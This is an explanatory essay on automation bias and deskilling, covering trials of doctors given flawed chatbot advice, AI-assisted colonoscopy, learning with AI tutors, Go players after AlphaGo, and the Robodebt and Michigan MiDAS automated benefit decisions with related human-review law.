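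*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. Those who relied on the flight instruments alone did better. A likely reason is that people see little need to check the dials when the computer is nearly always right, so they are unprepared when it fails.

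Airline pilots make the same errors as students in a basic simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot may therefore tell an investigator about a check that never took place.

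### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

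| Measure | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, the raw gap in reasoning scores on those cases was about 23 points. Making the advice optional did not protect the doctors, since about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

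The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice. It also made the program wrong half the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The harm in practice depends on both how often the program fails and how readily doctors follow it.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when a program suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it suggested a wrong one. If clinicians working alone were right 55 percent of the time (a hypothetical figure), the program would have to be right in more than two-thirds of cases to improve their results. Some of the gap between the two reported accuracy rates may exist because the program fails on patients who are hard for anyone to diagnose.

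The clinicians' confidence did not vary with the program's accuracy, so a doctor's confidence offers little protection against bad advice. They reported somewhat more confidence with the program than without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers. Several companies sell programs that mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

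Four Polish centres introduced such a program in late 2021 and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations from roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
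|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with the program on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in unaided examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study.

The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. Every doctor in the study started using the program, so there was no comparison group of similar doctors working without it over the same months. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.

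Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. Age alone cannot explain the decline. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points. The median age fell by only three years. The decline also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

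Part of the decline may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest detection rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

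The strangest result is in the last row of the table. A pooled analysis of randomised trials had found that such programs raise detection by about eight percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with the program on than before they had ever used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the unaided arm had already become worse through using AI on other days. Alternatively, the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The study's data don't show which explanation is correct.

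Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have paid less attention on days without the program because they had become used to its help. In that case, their performance should recover once they stop using it.

### What happened when doctors gave up the program

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without an AI program, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) measuring five millimetres or more.

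| Doctors | Before | With the program | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, so the study found no lasting loss or gain in skill.

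The study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The low end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, almost as many percentage points as in Poland. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the third phase, and the expected improvement could hide a loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase, and one did only 14.

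The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using the program. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using such a program, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. The evidence for lasting deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore weak, but researchers have so far studied only a few dozen doctors, all doing the same procedure.

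### Learning with the answer within reach

There is stronger evidence that people can fail to learn when they rely on AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice than students who never had it, but worse on a later test without AI. A version that acted as a tutor largely avoided this harm. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of programming tools.

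In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave 354 people fraction problems. Those with an AI assistant could type "answer?" and receive the solution. Once the assistant was removed, they did worse and were less persistent than the control group. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an average loss of about 0.42 standard deviations across all of Liu's trials, which had 1,222 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average AI user at about the 34th percentile of the control group. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

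These tests came soon after practice, so they may partly measure a lack of warm-up. But the same overview describes a study by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

AI has also improved unaided performance. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain was still there a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. (The participants chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been better students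 to begin with.)

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that normally gave only guidance and supplied a full answer only if the user explicitly asked. The task was again fractions. People who had practised with the assistant later answered 62 percent of the test questions correctly on their own, against 65 percent for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include a substantial harm or a moderate benefit.

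Fewer than 40 percent of the people with this assistant ever asked for a full answer. In Liu's work, 61 percent said they had used AI mainly to get answers. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a small obstacle between the learner and the answer can matter. This would fit the Dreyfus brothers' stages of skill, in which learners improve by making their own choices and living with the results.

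### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence that a machine can make experts better comes from professional Go players. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion, and other programs stronger than any human soon became available. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

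Another very strong program, KataGo, evaluated the moves. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the human had played. If these chances were 55 and 52 percent, the human's move scored 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. The average quality of play was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before 2016, such moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by about 0.6 points and the new ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap. Players also left the familiar sequences earlier in the game.

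Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, by which time almost every game has reached a position that neither player can have seen before. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

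This too is a before-and-after study without a comparison group, so it cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. Its evidence is still much stronger than the Polish study's, because it has decades of earlier data and the change came soon after the programs did. Players who train with programs like KataGo may pick up moves that such programs overrate, but this is unlikely to explain much of the rise, since these programs beat every human.

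Chess professionals were already skilled before chess programs arrived, and they still have to play tournament games unaided. They can use a program afterwards to find their mistakes. By contrast, a student who asks a machine for the answer to a fraction problem does none of the work first.

### Ways of working that protect judgement

Doctors can be warned when a piece of machine advice looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this with 72 doctors and six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the program's general accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is direct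 evidence from a randomised trial, but the trial tested both kinds of information together, so it cannot show which one helped. The doctors were also still relying on machines, and the light would be green if all three models shared a mistake.

Maier and colleagues showed some participants how much help they had been requesting from the AI and what this meant for their own practice. These participants asked for full answers less often and did better on the unaided test. The evidence for the better test performance is borderline, because the 95 percent interval just includes no effect. They also did only about as well as people who had never had AI. Awarding more points for answers reached with less help made people use the assistant less but did not improve their test results.

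Showing people that machines make errors has mixed results. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on two-person crews, training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the machine didn't flag). This is probably because a trained person can question advice but has nothing to question when the machine gives none. Seeing errors can also make people reject good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases where clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a program fail, even though it was performing as well as expected.

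The two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Telling pilots they would be held accountable also had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable.

There is a good reason for doctors to decide before seeing a program's advice, but less evidence for the practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the program's result and the doctor's final decision. A hospital can then count how often the program corrected a mistake and how often it led a doctor to abandon a right answer. In one small experiment that the review describes, 20 people scanned the same five patients, and 69.8 percent of their recommendations about whether to take a tissue sample were right before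 the program's input and 69.2 percent after it. These averages don't show whether the program changed nothing or did about as much harm as good.

Regular unaided practice is the most natural remedy for deskilling, but the evidence for it is indirect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, found that later unaided performance was more closely tied to how much people kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they asked for help, though this was only an association. The Go players fit the same pattern. But the Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without the program when their detection rate fell. If AI did cause that fall, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it.

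## When fixed rules decided people's benefits

The doctors who used an AI program during colonoscopies could ignore it whenever they disagreed. But between 2013 and 2019, governments in Michigan and Australia used computers to accuse people of fraud or send them debt notices, often without anyone reviewing the case first. Neither system needed to be as elaborate as MYCIN, and a clerk could have applied the rules that caused most of the harm with a pocket calculator.

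### Robodebt and the average fortnight

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. People's entitlements depended on their income in each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The scheme compared these reports with the tax office's figures from employers, which gave only a total for the year or for a period of employment.

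Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while claiming. The employer's record gives her pay as A$13,000 for the year. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The computer finds a discrepancy between A$13,000 and the zero she reported, and asks her to explain it online.
2. If she doesn't reply, or simply confirms that she earned A$13,000, it divides the total by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight.
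3. She now appears to have earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed.
4. The computer works out how much benefit she should have received with that income and sends her a debt for the difference.

The size of the debt depends on the income test. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified, made-up test), she has apparently been overpaid A$200 each fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. The department often added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the debt to A$2,860, even though she owes nothing.

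If the employer had recorded that her job ended halfway through the year, the computer would have spread her pay over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in part in the campaign group Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, explains that the recorded period might not match the time actually worked. Even correct dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed every week. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging also works badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

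Averaging can also miss a real debt. If someone hides A$2,000 earned in a single fortnight, the computer averages it to A$77 a fortnight, which is below the A$100 limit, and finds no debt.

Before Robodebt, the department seldom used averaging, and when it did, it usually had the recipient's agreement or other evidence that the income was regular. Compliance officers looked at the file and could ask employers for information. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure. The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year. It now planned to apply the process to 866,857 from three financial years, and expected most cases to go through online without staff.

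### What officials knew, and what it cost

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In the same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with ones that staff had worked out by hand. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), just over 95 percent of the averaged debts were different. (That does not mean they were all too high.)

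In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. By the time the plan reached Cabinet in March, they had removed the references to averaging and added an assurance that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal problem had disappeared, a finding he rejected.

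More warnings followed. A pilot suggested that about 60 percent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. A tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The scheme ran for almost three more years after January 2017, when the minister then in charge learned that a staff member had told a journalist about false debts and about orders not to check the computer's results against evidence already on file.

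According to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest compensation, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some of these people had been overpaid and still owed money when officials recalculated their debts properly, but the law did not allow the government to claim any of the debts on the basis of averaging alone.

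In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the debts. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them, and found that these deaths had not led to a proper review of the scheme. It also concluded that the scheme could never have achieved the promised savings. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

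A class action ended in 2021 with a payment of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, some of which suggested that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care. The claimants went back to court. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports about 125,000 registered claimants.

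The National Anti-Corruption Commission also investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had deliberately misled officials at the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared for Cabinet, and the other had deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because some key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

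### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with records from employers and other sources. For nearly two years, it could issue a finding of fraud based on a mismatch without a human decision.

A federal appeals court described the procedure in 2019, based on the claimants' allegations. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire did not explain what had aroused suspicion. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS was working through cases from as far back as 2007, which may help explain why many of the questionnaires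 went to online accounts that people no longer used.

The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Many of the mismatches were false, for much the same reason as in Australia. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter. Suppose a man earns $650 a week for six weeks, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Dividing his $3,900 by 13 makes it look as though he earned $300 in each week he claimed benefits. Averaged quarterly wages contributed to 72 percent of one large group of findings that the agency later overturned.

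The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, then reviewed the old ones. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), a trade union newspaper article, gives the exact figures for the first review. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, gives those for the second.

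| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| The computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The well-known 93 percent figure therefore applies only to the findings in the first row. About 28,000 findings had some staff involvement. If the agency overturned the rest of them at the same rate, about 34,000 findings were wrong in total. This is closer to the 40,000 people the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes as wrongly accused than to the 20,000 the agency first acknowledged.

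The second row shows that nearly half of the findings staff had a part in were wrong, which suggests that involving a person is not enough. Staff may have trusted the computer too readily, a tendency called automation bias, or used the same averaged wages. They may still have reduced the number of mistakes, although their cases may also have been different, for instance because the claimant had replied.

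Individual claimants could appeal, if they found out in time and could afford it. Michigan Public (2015) reported on a man named Patterson who paid a lawyer $2,000 that he had saved for his taxes. A judge found no evidence of fraud and cleared him.

Others sued. In 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to change its procedures, and that August the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In a separate case, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair hearing. The state settled that case for $20 million, which was due to reach the claimants in 2024, after a wait of nearly nine years.

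### How much of this Dreyfus explains

Income averaging is a good example of Hubert Dreyfus's point that everyday rules hold only under normal conditions. It gives the right answer for a person with a steady wage, and before Robodebt, compliance officers who used it first checked whether the person had one. Robodebt applied the rule without that check and, like other brittle systems, gave no sign when an answer was worse than the rest.

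However, the case against Robodebt is mainly that it used a false rule, and much less that it used rules at all. The correct method was also a rule, because the law required officials to use what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Officials didn't need an expert's intuition to see that a woman who was unemployed in May had no wages that month, and a computer with a complete set of payslips could have done the calculation perfectly.

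Michigan's fraud findings are a better example of what worried Dreyfus. Fraud depends on intent. A claimant may report the wrong figure because she is lying, because the form is confusing, or because her employer paid her late, and the records can look the same in each case. Deciding between these explanations takes judgement about a particular person, which MiDAS replaced with a test of whether she had answered a questionnaire.

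Bad data caused trouble in both places, but the Dreyfus theory does little to explain it. The Australian whistleblower described computers counting the same income twice because they had misidentified an employer. In Michigan, according to a 2014 report on the project, older cases were complicated partly because staff had to work with records converted from a previous system. Human officials would also have made mistakes with these records, though one who knew the claimant's file might have noticed that she seemed to have two identical jobs.

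Making claimants disprove an accusation was a legal and political choice. Australian officials defended averaging as a last resort, for people who had not taken the chance to provide better information. But a failure to reply did not show what someone had earned, and the department was asking for details of jobs up to five years old from people it had never told to keep their payslips. Clerks could have sent the same letters, though the department would have needed far more of them and some might have objected.

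The removal of staff comes closest to the Dreyfus brothers' warning about a society that trusts only calculation. Australia still had people who knew how to investigate an overpayment, but their managers stopped them from using that knowledge.

A theory of expertise does not explain why the warnings were ignored, and better software would not have prevented it. The brothers complained that institutions listen only to people who can give explicit reasons, but the government lawyers had given explicit reasons in writing, and they were right. Senior officials hid the advice because it threatened a budget measure that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

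### When a fixed rule protects the claimant

Officials should not decide every case as they see fit, because they disagree with each other a great deal. In a 2013 study of disability benefits in the United States, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated that about 23 percent of applicants could have been accepted or refused depending on which examiner got the file. Applicants have no control over which examiner they get, and may never find out that it mattered. Discretion also lets an official favour people who are articulate, familiar or easy to like.

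Fixed rules can give a claimant something to rely on. The Australian tribunal could reject debts calculated from averaged income because the law specified fortnightly income. If the law had let officials use any method they considered reasonable, the claimants would have had a much weaker case.

The 2026 settlement shows another advantage of fixed rules. Claimants who had repaid money towards debts based entirely on averaging can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those harmed more seriously can ask for an individual assessment, which may bring them much more but requires evidence. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects fixed payments to be made by March 2027, whereas individual payments are not due to start until mid-2028. The fixed sum is also crude, but the cost of that falls on the government rather than the claimant, and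 nobody has to accept it.

This suggests that a computer can safely approve a benefit payment when the records clearly support it, because a mistaken approval does limited harm. But a person should have to look at the evidence before a refusal, a debt or an accusation takes effect.

### Legal rights to human review

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right covers simple arithmetic, such as Robodebt's division of annual income by 26, as well as neural networks. It would therefore probably have applied to a European version of Robodebt wherever no official took a real part in the decision.

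The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A benefits agency is most likely to rely on a law, which must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them.

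The meaning of "solely" also matters, since an agency could have someone press a button at the end and claim that the decision wasn't solely automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's automatically produced score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties, but only for systems that count as AI. Under the Act, an AI system is one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. The preamble includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The European Commission's guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example, so MYCIN would count. But the preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules defined solely by people.

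People wrote MYCIN's rules as well, so the boundary is not obvious. The difference seems to be that MYCIN's inference engine combined its rules to reach conclusions about patients nobody had described in advance. Robodebt's averaging did nothing like that and would probably fall outside the Act. This is odd, because a simple program can do as much damage as a sophisticated one if applied to enough people. The GDPR has to cover such programs instead.

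For systems that do qualify, the Act treats as high-risk those that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. (For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.)

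From then on, developers will have to design each high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Australian staff who were forbidden to compare a computer's result with the evidence on file lacked that authority.

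Even a well-trained reviewer may miss a false rule if the job is only to check that the computer applied it correctly. An official who checked the sum in the Robodebt example would have found that 13,000 divided by 26 is 500. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that Australia consider laws requiring agencies to explain in plain language how they automate decisions, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. If welfare lawyers had seen the averaging rule in 2015, they could have pointed out what was wrong with it before the first letter went out.
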